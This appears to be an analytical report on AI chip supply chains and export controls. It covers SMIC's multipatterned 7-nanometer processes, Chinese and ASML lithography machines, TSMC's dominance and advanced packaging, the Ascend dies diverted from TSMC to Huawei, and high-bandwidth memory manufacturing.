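The simplest way around the limit is to split the pattern between two masks. The factory exposes every other line and etches it into a layer on the wafer. Then it coats the wafer again, exposes the lines in the gaps and etches them too. Each exposure stays within the machine's limit, and the wafer ends up with twice as many lines as one exposure could print. But if the second set lands 3 nanometers too far left, every line in it is too close to one neighbor and too far from the other.

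Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem by using the scanner only once to place the lines:

1. The scanner prints widely spaced lines, and an etching tool carves them into a temporary material.
2. A deposition tool covers everything with a thin, even film, including the side walls of the lines.
3. An etching tool removes the film from all horizontal surfaces, so that only the strips on the side walls remain.
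4. Another etch removes the temporary lines. Each leaves two strips behind, one from each wall.
5. The scanner exposes the wafer again, often more than once, to mark where the strips should be cut, since a circuit needs short pieces of wire as well as long parallel lines.

The thickness of the film now determines the spacing, and factories can control thickness very well. Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the strips as the new temporary lines, so each printed line becomes four.

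*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) shows how SMIC uses these methods. It examines the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3, its most advanced process. The researchers, from SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory, cut the chip open and inferred the patterning from the spacing of its parts.

| Part of the chip | Spacing | Likely method | Spacing the scanner must print |
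|---|---|---|---|
| Fins (the silicon ridges that carry a transistor's current) | 32 nm | Quadruple patterning | 128 nm |
| Lowest layer of wires | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning | 130 nm |
| Second layer of wires | 38 nm | Double patterning | 76 nm |
| Third layer of wires | 40 nm | Double patterning | 80 nm |
| Middle layers of wires | 80–148 nm | Single exposure | 80–148 nm |

Everything in the last column is above 72 nanometers, so an immersion machine can print it. The lowest wires in TSMC's comparable process, N6, are about 40 nanometers apart and are made without quadruple patterning.

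### What the extra steps cost

Every extra exposure takes up scanner time. ASML's current flagship immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If a layer needs one exposure for the lines and two more for the cuts, the machine finishes only 110 wafers an hour for that layer, about half of what ASML's main EUV model can do in a single pass.

The wafer also goes back through the deposition and etching tools for each round of strips, so a factory without EUV needs more of those tools. A shortage of such equipment, rather than lithography, may have limited SMIC at first. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites industry sources who told CSIS that SMIC needed more etching, deposition and inspection equipment to expand its 7-nanometer production.

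Alignment is also harder, because the strips align themselves but the cuts and the connections to the layers above and below don't. Tom's Hardware puts the flagship's overlay error, which is the error in placing one exposure on top of another, at 2.5 nanometers. On N+3 the lowest wires are 21.5 to 24 nanometers wide, with gaps of roughly 10 nanometers between them, so a 2.5-nanometer error is about a quarter of the gap. If two exposures each have an independent error of that size, the typical error between them is about 3.5 nanometers (2.5 × √2). Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* notes that these errors become steadily more serious as a factory pushes multipatterning further.

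Each step can also damage some of the dies, and small losses add up in a process with many hundreds of steps. As an illustration, if 100 added steps each leave 99.9 percent of the dies unharmed, only about 90 percent survive all of them (0.999¹⁰⁰).

TrendForce's *Decoding China's Lithography Push to Challenge ASML* (2025) cites an estimate from investors that a 5-nanometer wafer from SMIC could cost up to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with a yield as low as 33 percent. The estimate is third-hand and dates from before the process was in production, so it is a rough guide at best.

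### From N+1 to N+3, and whether to call it 5 nanometers

SMIC's 7-nanometer processes are called N+1, N+2 and N+3. SemiAnalysis reported the first N+1 chips in 2022. N+2 followed in late 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, which gave Huawei its own phone processor again three years after it lost access to TSMC. N+3 appeared in the Kirin 9030 at the end of 2025.

Transistor density is a better guide to progress than node names. Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of transistors that sit in rows of fixed height. A cell's width is a multiple of the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. All else equal, density is therefore inversely proportional to cell height times gate pitch.

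| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | about 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 170 nm | 53 nm | 163.6 |

The measurements and projections come from STEEL Team and colleagues. The N+2 density follows from applying the proportion to their dimensions.

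By this measure, N+3 is about 5 percent denser than N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7-nanometer process made with EUV. It is about 18 percent less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometer process, which STEEL Team and colleagues consider comparable to the projected N+4. TechInsights, in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), also describes N+3 as a scaled-up 7-nanometer process and finds it significantly less advanced than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung.

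For AI chips, "7-nanometer class" is a less misleading label for SMIC's N+3 process than "5 nanometers." Sources that say "5 nanometers" usually do so because N+3 is the generation after the one everybody calls 7 nanometers, and SMIC publishes no roadmap that would settle the name. Some of N+3's dimensions also look very advanced on their own. Its lowest wires are spaced more tightly than the 36 nanometers that Intel ships on 18A, a far more advanced process. But these wires only connect transistors inside a cell, and Intel has less need to pack them tightly because it has moved its power wiring to the back of the wafer.

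The two laboratories seem to disagree on where the extra density came from. According to Wccftech, TechInsights saw little improvement in the transistors themselves, including the gate pitch. STEEL Team and colleagues measured a gate pitch 9.5 percent smaller than on N+2, along with more closely spaced wires. They also found several layout tricks, such as placing the electrical contact directly on top of the active part of the transistor. TSMC's N6 puts the contact to the side, which takes more space.

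Transistor density is a poor guide to power consumption. The fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores draws 1 watt and is 20 percent faster at integer arithmetic. Part of that gap is due to Huawei's design and part to Apple's use of newer TSMC processes. An AI data center built with SMIC's chips would likewise need more electricity for the same work.

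Moving from N+3 to the projected N+4 looks harder for SMIC than moving from N+2 to N+3. SMIC would have to bring its third layer of wires down to about 35 nanometers, which double patterning can't do, so another layer would need quadruple patterning. The second layer might need it as well, unless SMIC changes the layout. STEEL Team and colleagues consider each change plausible by itself but expect the combination to take longer, cost more and leave less margin for error. N+5 would also require moving wiring to the back of the wafer. Epoch AI expects N+4 to reach Huawei's AI chips with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. N+4 would increase density by about a fifth, similar to the gain from N+2 to N+3.

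### How many wafers

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated its capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative. The 2025 figure is close to SMIC's target of 50,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, as reported by CSIS's sources.

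A newer estimate is much lower. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, reported in February that all of China made fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month. The government wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some of Nikkei's sources mentioned another 500,000 by 2030.

The gap could come from the difference between capacity and output, since a factory may own tools that it hasn't yet got working together. But if both numbers were right, SMIC would have used less than half of its most valuable capacity while customers were waiting for it. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that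 SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, though most of that capacity is for older processes. So either SemiAnalysis was too optimistic about the pace of expansion, or Nikkei's sources counted only part of the production. A reasonable range for the start of 2026 is 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month.

SMIC has little reason to expect weaker demand. Its third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun told reporters that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. The AI-related products he credited for the quarter were power-management, memory and controller chips, so the revenue figure provides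 almost no information about the 7-nanometer lines.

TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) relays a Reuters report that a second Chinese manufacturer, Huali, is preparing a 7-nanometer process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. Huali, the contract manufacturing arm of Hua Hong Group, aims for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the Chinese chip designer Biren is using the line for a prototype. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* compares that target with TSMC's total of around 1.3 million wafers a month across all its processes.

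Huali's volume is too small to change the totals much, but its existence matters for how governments write controls. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the Chinese government told it to. The hardest part of a 7-nanometer process is knowing how to run it, and once several companies know, restrictions that name only SMIC will be less effective.

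Huawei's own network of factories could add capacity. In 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reporting that these factories might together outproduce SMIC by 2026. That looks premature. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources said that one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, was a base for development and pilot lines, and that others were still preparing to make advanced chips. In August, James still called SMIC the only 7-nanometer foundry in China.

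### Why smaller dies help so much

The number of wafers matters less than the number of working chips that SMIC gets from them. Epoch AI applies the simple yield formula, Y = e^(−A × D), to the Kirin 9020, a phone processor with a die area A of 137 square millimeters. Suppose that 70 percent of these dies work. The defect density must then be

D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 per cm²

and a die of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest a scanner can print, would have a yield of

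Y = e^(−8 × 0.26) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percent. The factory and its defects are exactly the same in both cases. Only the size of the die has changed.

This helps explain why published assessments of SMIC's yields differ so much. After the Kirin 9000S came out, SemiAnalysis credited SMIC with good yields. In 2025, the same firm called yields on the 7-nanometer processes poor, partly because dies for AI chips are so large. In early 2025, CSIS estimated a yield of about 20 percent for the Ascend 910C, and Tom's Hardware reports that about four out of five dies for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, miss their targets. At Epoch AI's defect density, the 910C's 665-square-millimeter die would have a yield of 18 percent. The formula therefore predicts that the same factory could do well with phone chips and badly with AI chips. However, the 70 percent is Epoch AI's assumption, not a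 measurement.

At the same defect density, Huawei's switch to smaller dies for the Ascend 950 more than triples the number of two-die chips it gets from a wafer.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging | 7 | 25 |

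Huawei gives up some performance per chip to get far more chips. Part of the gain comes from using 40 percent less logic silicon in each 950. The working silicon per wafer also roughly doubles, from about 9,400 to 20,000 square millimeters, because each defect ruins a smaller die.

The calculation also gives a rough idea of how many wafers Huawei needs. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. In early 2025, about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, according to a CSIS passage on SemiWiki. If the same share of 950s survives, Huawei needs around 4,700 wafers a month. N+3 is a newer and more complicated process, so its defect density may be higher. At 0.4 defects per square centimeter, Huawei would need about 8,000 wafers a month, which is still less than half of Nikkei's low figure for China's output. The same lines also have to make phone processors and chips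 for Huawei's competitors, which may be why other designers complain of a shortage even though Huawei's production depends more on memory.

### ASML's immersion machines in China

All of these chips are made on immersion DUV machines from ASML, which has 98.7 percent of the market. That share makes immersion DUV a second lithography chokepoint, but China already has these machines, unlike EUV machines.

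Public figures on how many DUV machines SMIC has measure different things. AI Futures Project's count of about 180 covers only China's imports from 2021 to 2024, and it doesn't show which factories got them. Some probably went to plants in China owned by foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix. Still, the count is plausible. It works out to 45 machines a year, which would be about a third of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML delivers annually if nearly all of them were immersion models. That is comparable to China's share of ASML's system sales, which was 41 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025.

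CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites industry sources who said in December 2024 that SMIC had enough ASML immersion equipment to produce 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nanometers and below. SMIC had acquired these machines before the Dutch controls of 2023 took effect. SemiWiki reproduces the 85,000 figure from CSIS.

As a rough estimate, if each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures and a scanner processes 330 wafers an hour, running 70 percent of the time, one scanner can make about 166,000 exposures a month. At that rate, 85,000 wafers a month would require about 20 scanners, or about 31 if each wafer needs 60 exposures. SMIC's older machines are slower, so the real number is probably higher. But SMIC's advanced production seems to need only a few dozen machines, a modest share of the 180. Memory makers and factories for older chips can account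 for the rest.

Cutting off new scanner sales would therefore do little to SMIC's current production of advanced chips, at least at first. It would limit expansion, but meeting China's 2027 targets would take perhaps a few dozen more scanners, some of which could come from factories that make older chips. Patel and colleagues point out that the NXT:1980 models still on sale to China can make 7-nanometer chips, and that even certain SMIC facilities may receive them. Controls on "advanced" machines don't work well if chipmakers can use multipatterning to make advanced chips on ordinary ones.

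China's purchases from ASML have fallen since the stockpiling of earlier years. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, puts China's share of ASML's net sales at about 16 percent in the first half of 2026. Lower sales don't reduce the number of machines already in Chinese factories.

Those machines need spare parts and maintenance, so ASML's home government could restrict the use of machines already sold, which a sales ban can't do. The MATCH Act would prohibit this servicing. It is hard to say how quickly output would fall. Chinese factories have been preparing by hiring third-party engineers and buying parts on the gray market, according to Tom's Hardware. They could also take some machines apart to keep others running. Overlay would probably get worse before the machines stopped working,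 and 7-nanometer chips tolerate the least overlay error.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

A domestic machine would free Chinese factories from that dependence. In July 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. ASML's shares fell 8 percent. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which was little known and had no website.

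Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital from two state-owned shareholders. Reuters' source said it had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a startup with ties to Huawei. SMIC had been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since 2025. The machine resembles ASML's NXT:1950i, released in 2008. Yuliangsheng reportedly delivered three units of its machine for trials.

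The new machine reportedly prints features for 28-nanometer chips in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometers through multipatterning. Nobody has shown it in public or released figures for its speed or overlay. Reuters' source said it needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's machines. The planned customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

Reports differ on whether customers have received the first machines. The Straits Times expected deliveries later in 2026, but a day later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. These machines are for validation, in which engineers run test wafers to check whether the machine is accurate and reliable enough for production. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase warned that a handful of machines proves little about yield, overlay and throughput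 over thousands of wafer runs.

SMEE's history is a reason for caution. In 2023, one of its shareholders announced a 28-nanometer immersion machine and then withdrew the claim, and no factory ever used the machine. At a trade fair in November 2026, SMEE showed a model of a new lithography platform and said that its machines had processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. According to the Global Times, the new platform is dry, not immersion. The wafer count suggests that SMEE can now build reliable machines of older types, but it isn't evidence about Aishengna's machine.

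Imported parts and materials are another weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan, and that delays in replacing them with domestic parts have held production to about five machines this year. The plan for 20 in 2027 depends on Chinese suppliers that aren't ready yet, or on Japan continuing to sell. Nearly all immersion photoresist is also foreign, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). For now, a ban on Japanese parts and materials could stop China's domestic immersion DUV machines.

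Five machines are less than 4 percent of ASML's annual deliveries, and 20 would be about 15 percent. But ASML supplies the whole world, and SMIC's advanced lines may need only a few dozen scanners, so 20 machines as good as ASML's would be a large addition. A machine that runs at half the speed adds only half as much capacity, however, and one with poor overlay can't print the tightest layers at all.

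A Chinese machine designed for 28-nanometer chips could still be useful sooner than the forecasts for a Chinese 7-nanometer machine suggest. On N+3, the wires in several middle layers are 128 to 148 nanometers apart, which is well within such a machine's capability, and these layers tolerate larger alignment errors. SMIC could also use Chinese machines for its older products and move the ASML machines from those lines to 7-nanometer production.

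## TSMC's leading-edge fabrication and packaging

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. In 2024 it made 11,878 different products for 522 customers, according to TSMC (2025). Huawei was one of its largest customers until US rules cut it off in 2020. Huawei now has to rely on SMIC's multipatterned 7-nanometer chips, while TSMC has advanced to 3 and 2 nanometers, where it has very little competition.

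### Why so few companies make the newest chips

Almost no one can afford to build the newest chip factories. In January 2026, TSMC set its capital budget for the year at $52 billion to $56 billion. By October it had raised the budget to $60 billion to $64 billion, according to 张's account of the company's earnings call in *台积电法说会*. That is nearly five times the $12.63 billion that Samsung, the second-largest foundry, took in from all its foundry customers in 2025. TSMC can pay for this out of profits. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned the equivalent of about $24 billion and spent $13.8 billion on factories and equipment.

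A new process also starts with many defects, and engineers find them by running wafers and studying what failed. The foundry with the most orders therefore learns fastest, which raises its yields and brings in more orders. Epoch AI estimates that the world's foundries made 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nanometers for the chips of 2025, about 90 percent of them at TSMC. That is roughly 250,000 TSMC wafers a month, or six to twelve times what China was making at 7 nanometers and below at the start of 2026.

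Customers are also slow to leave. A chip designer bases a design on one foundry's rules for the width and spacing of circuit features and on its library of tested circuit blocks. Moving the design elsewhere means redoing much of the layout, paying for new masks and testing everything again, so designers commit years ahead. TSMC does not plan volume production on its A14 process until 2028, but its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that more customers were already working on it than on the 2-nanometer process at the same stage.

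### How large TSMC's share is

TSMC took 72.5 percent of the revenue of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC 5.4 percent. TSMC's share was 64.4 percent in 2024 and 69.9 percent in 2025, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reports, so the market has become more concentrated during the AI boom. (A figure of 44 percent is also in circulation. It comes from the research firm IDC and refers to a wider market that it calls "Foundry 2.0".)

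Foundry revenue includes many cheap chips made on old processes, such as most of those SMIC sells. The 90 percent share at 3 to 5 nanometers is more relevant to export controls on AI chips.

TSMC's share of AI accelerators is probably higher still. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Wei told investors that almost all AI companies work with TSMC (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Epoch AI's production estimates allow a rough check. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are about 80 percent of China's output, so the Chinese total is about 1.1 million, compared with 23 million for Nvidia alone. TSMC therefore makes well over 90 percent of the world's new AI chips, measured by computing power.

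### Samsung and Intel

Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Being first has not won either company much business from other chip designers so far. TSMC's 2-nanometer process made up 8 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, only the process's second quarter on sale. That was more than $3 billion, about as much as Samsung's whole foundry business brought in during the second quarter.

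Samsung is the more established alternative. *Foundry 2.0*, an IDC analysis (Zeng 2026), reports that yields on Samsung's 2-nanometer process are gradually improving and that the company has a $16.5 billion long-term agreement with Tesla and an order for Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU accelerator. But Samsung's foundry revenue grew by only 1.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while TSMC's grew by 12.1 percent.

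Intel has only just signed the first outside customer for its 18A generation of chips, a deal its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced on November 18. The customer will use a variant called 18A-P, which has been in risk production, a trial stage before mass production, since June. Intel has disclosed neither the customer's name nor the volume, so it is too early to say how much revenue the deal will bring in, as 박 (2026) points out in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*. Eight large chip designers, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, are reportedly evaluating Intel's next process, 14A, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026). An evaluation costs a designer little and helps it bargain with TSMC. Intel would also need factories for these customers, but it canceled projects in three countries and then ran short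 of capacity, as James (2026) recounts in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*.

Both companies may get orders simply because TSMC is full. Its lines for 3-, 4- and 5-nanometer chips were fully booked in the second quarter, and Wei could not say in October whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow. He said, however, that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. TSMC is also in talks with Terafab, the chip factory project of Tesla and SpaceX, on condition that TSMC runs any plant they share.

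Suppose Samsung and Intel succeed, and TSMC's share of leading-edge production falls from 90 percent to 60, with 25 percent for Samsung and 15 for Intel. If Samsung holds the other 10 percent today, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would fall from 8,200 (90² + 10²) to 4,450 (60² + 25² + 15²). American chip designers would have more choice, but Huawei would not if South Korea and the United States enforce the same restrictions as Taiwan. The index can therefore fall by almost half without weakening the export controls. The United States and its partners would also be less exposed to an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, where TSMC plans to build 13 more advanced factories in the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

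A second supplier does carry a risk, because each foundry screens its own customers and a foundry short of orders has more reason to accept a doubtful customer. Patel and colleagues describe a similar case in the memory market, where Samsung had failed to win Western accelerator makers as customers and instead sold its HBM to Chinese buyers, much of it in the weeks before US restrictions took effect.

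### The density gap

TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, packs transistors about twice as densely as SMIC's N+3. Huawei therefore needs twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors, and larger dies have lower yields.

Epoch AI expects the gap to remain roughly twofold until 2030 because both companies are improving at similar rates. By the time SMIC's N+4 reaches Huawei's AI chips in late 2028, Nvidia should be using TSMC's A16, a 1.6-nanometer-class process.

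| | Process for Nvidia's chips | Process for Huawei's chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | N3P: 224 million per mm² | N+3: 113 million per mm² | 2.0 |
| 2028 | A16: over 250 million per mm² | N+4: about 137 million per mm² | 1.8 or more |

The A16 figure is half of the 500 million that Epoch AI gives for two stacked layers. N+4's projected density is about what TSMC's 5-nanometer process reached in 2020, so by this measure SMIC would be eight years behind.

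To catch up, SMIC would have to improve much faster than TSMC, but it can only add more multipatterning, while TSMC can buy better EUV machines. A Chinese EUV machine would change this, but none of the forecasts puts one in large-scale use before 2030. The outlook for the end of the decade is still less certain than for 2028. SemiAnalysis's laboratory projects 164 million transistors per square millimeter for SMIC's N+5, and TSMC would need nearly 330 million to keep its density at twice SMIC's.

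### How advanced packaging works

The size limit on a logic die, about 850 square millimeters, is the largest area that a scanner can print in one exposure. Engineers call this area a reticle, after another word for the mask. Designers get around the limit by joining several dies on an interposer, since an ordinary circuit board cannot hold enough wires. TSMC's main method is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate":

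1. The factory makes interposers on a silicon wafer, with vertical connections that run through the silicon.
2. Machines place the logic dies and the stacks of HBM side by side on each interposer and join them to it with thousands of tiny solder bumps.
3. The factory cuts the wafer apart and mounts each piece on a substrate, a larger base with coarser wiring that connects the chip to the server's circuit board.

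Much of the progress in AI chips now comes from larger packages. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's roadmap calls for packages of 5.5 reticles (about 4,700 square millimeters) in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and 14 (about 11,900 square millimeters) in 2028. Wei said in October that TSMC was producing five-reticle packages in volume with very good yields, and that he believed no other company could make them yet. The 9- and 14-reticle versions were still in development.

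Larger packages use up wafers quickly. A 30-centimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, so it could hold fewer than six 14-reticle packages even if the rectangular packages left no gaps at its round edge. TSMC is developing a version called CoPoS that uses large rectangular panels instead to keep costs down.

Packaging was one of the two main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. TSMC responded by expanding its CoWoS capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. In 2026 the shortage spread to 3-nanometer wafers, which The Decoder expects to go mostly to AI chips by 2027.

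A company can evidently increase its packaging capacity nearly fivefold in two years, while no foundry has expanded a leading-edge process that quickly from a comparable base while catching up with a rival. Packaging is also easier for competitors to enter. Microsoft has agreed to package chips of its own design with Intel's EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer. This deal is separate from Intel's agreement with its unnamed 18A-P customer.

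### Why packaging is a weaker chokepoint

Chinese firms have packaged chips for decades. Foreign chip companies outsourced much of their assembly to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which gained skill and scale that SMIC never had a chance to gain in leading-edge fabrication. The wiring on an interposer is also far coarser than on a logic die, so making one does not require EUV.

Chinese firms can also still buy many of the tools. Epoch AI reviewed the equipment for hybrid bonding, a more demanding method that joins copper pads directly, without solder. Huawei wants to use hybrid bonding to stack logic dies later in the decade.

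| Step | Main suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical connections through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Partly: Lam is, Tokyo Electron is not |
| Filling those connections with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Bonding one wafer to another | EV Group | No |
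| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Some of these steps have as few suppliers as lithography does. EV Group, an Austrian company, is the only supplier listed for bonding whole wafers, and the Dutch company Besi leads in bonding single dies. All the companies in the table come from the United States or countries friendly to it. Based on the number of suppliers alone, bonding tools would make a good chokepoint, but governments have not used them as one.

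Chinese buyers seem to be using the opportunity. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, and Besi also sells tools for ordinary packaging. Controls imposed now would come after a good deal of equipment had arrived. China is also working on replacements, and the toolmaker Naura presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

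Even with access to packaging tools, Huawei lost about a quarter of its 910Cs in packaging in early 2025, and each failure can waste two working logic dies and eight stacks of scarce memory. Huawei's plans also require much more from its packaging firms than they have delivered so far. It wants to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, but N+4 will provide only a fifth more density. If the rest came entirely from more silicon, the 970 would need 3.3 times the 950's logic area, or about 2,700 square millimeters in one package. Better circuit design could reduce that area, but Epoch AI still describes the roadmap as depending largely on packaging. Controlling bonding and inspection tools would therefore slow Huawei somewhat, but the lack of EUV limits every die it makes.

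### The Ascend dies that TSMC made

A dominant supplier can still end up supplying the target of export controls, even when its government cooperates with them. TSMC made more than 2.9 million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips after the US had barred it from doing so, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei obtained them through an intermediary that posed as an ordinary customer. Epoch AI values the 7-nanometer wafers bought this way in 2024 at roughly $500 million.

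The two estimates are reasonably consistent. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. With about 80 Ascend dies on each, that makes 4 million dies, so 2.9 million working dies would mean a yield of 73 percent. This is high for such a large die but possible on a process TSMC has run since 2018. Epoch AI's defect density implies an 18 percent yield for this die at SMIC. At that yield, SMIC would have needed about 201,000 wafers to make the same number of working dies, or between four and a half and ten months of China's entire advanced production at early 2026 rates.

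TechInsights exposed the arrangement in October 2024, when it took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying the intermediary. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it began requiring all foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless, for example, an approved designer or packaging firm vouches for it. Patel and colleagues judged the new checks insufficient in September 2025, and the US rule of November 2026 tightened them again.

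None of this recovered the dies Huawei already had. Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Those chips contain around 2 million dies, and making them would have taken about 2.6 million if a quarter of the packages failed. TSMC's dies could therefore have covered nearly all of Huawei's production in those two years, when SMIC was least able to supply it, although SMIC made some of the dies too. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by the middle of 2026. By then SMIC had expanded enough that memory limited production more than logic dies did.

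TSMC is harder to police than ASML, although both dominate their markets. ASML sells a few dozen enormous EUV machines a year, and its engineers keep visiting them after they are sold. TSMC has hundreds of customers and thousands of products, and a finished die fits in a pocket. TSMC may know exactly what it has made without knowing who will use it. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei was still getting networking chips and a 5-nanometer data-center processor from TSMC through front companies in 2025.

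Chinese companies' legal orders at TSMC also help Huawei. In 2025, the phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi could still have their processors made there. Without that access, they would have had to compete with Huawei for SMIC's 7-nanometer wafers.

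## High-bandwidth memory and its three main suppliers

When Chinese officials pressed Washington in 2025 to relax its export controls, they asked for high-bandwidth memory. According to Patel and colleagues, they did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. Huawei already had a stock of logic dies from TSMC and could expect more from SMIC, but it did not have enough memory to turn them all into accelerators.

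Three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM, and US rules have kept them from selling it to China since the end of 2024. China is beginning to make its own, about two years behind the leaders. HBM is the tightest limit on Huawei today but probably not the most durable one, because China is much further behind in lithography.

### How HBM is made

HBM stores data in DRAM, the same kind of memory that phones and computers use. What sets it apart is the assembly, which Epoch AI breaks down by the tools it needs:

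1. A memory factory makes DRAM dies on a wafer.
2. An etching tool cuts narrow holes deep into the silicon, and other tools line them and fill them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between the layers.
3. The factory glues the wafer to a carrier so that it won't break, and grinds it down to about 50 micrometers, roughly the thickness of a hair.
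4. It tests the dies, cuts them apart and discards the bad ones.
5. Machines stack eight, 12 or 16 good dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor, and join the layers with tiny solder bumps.
6. The factory tests the finished stack.

A packaging firm then places the stack beside the logic die.

Every added layer is another chance to ruin the layers below it. Suppose that each layer goes on successfully 98 percent of the time. The share of eight-layer stacks that work is then

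0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

or about 85 percent. For 12 layers it falls to 78 percent, and for 16 layers to 72 percent.

Many dies also fail before anyone stacks them. Engineers call the share of good dies on the wafer the front-end yield, and the share of stacks that survive assembly the back-end yield. If the front-end yield is 30 percent and the back-end yield 70 percent, the overall yield is

0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

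so only about a fifth of the silicon ends up in a stack that a customer can use.

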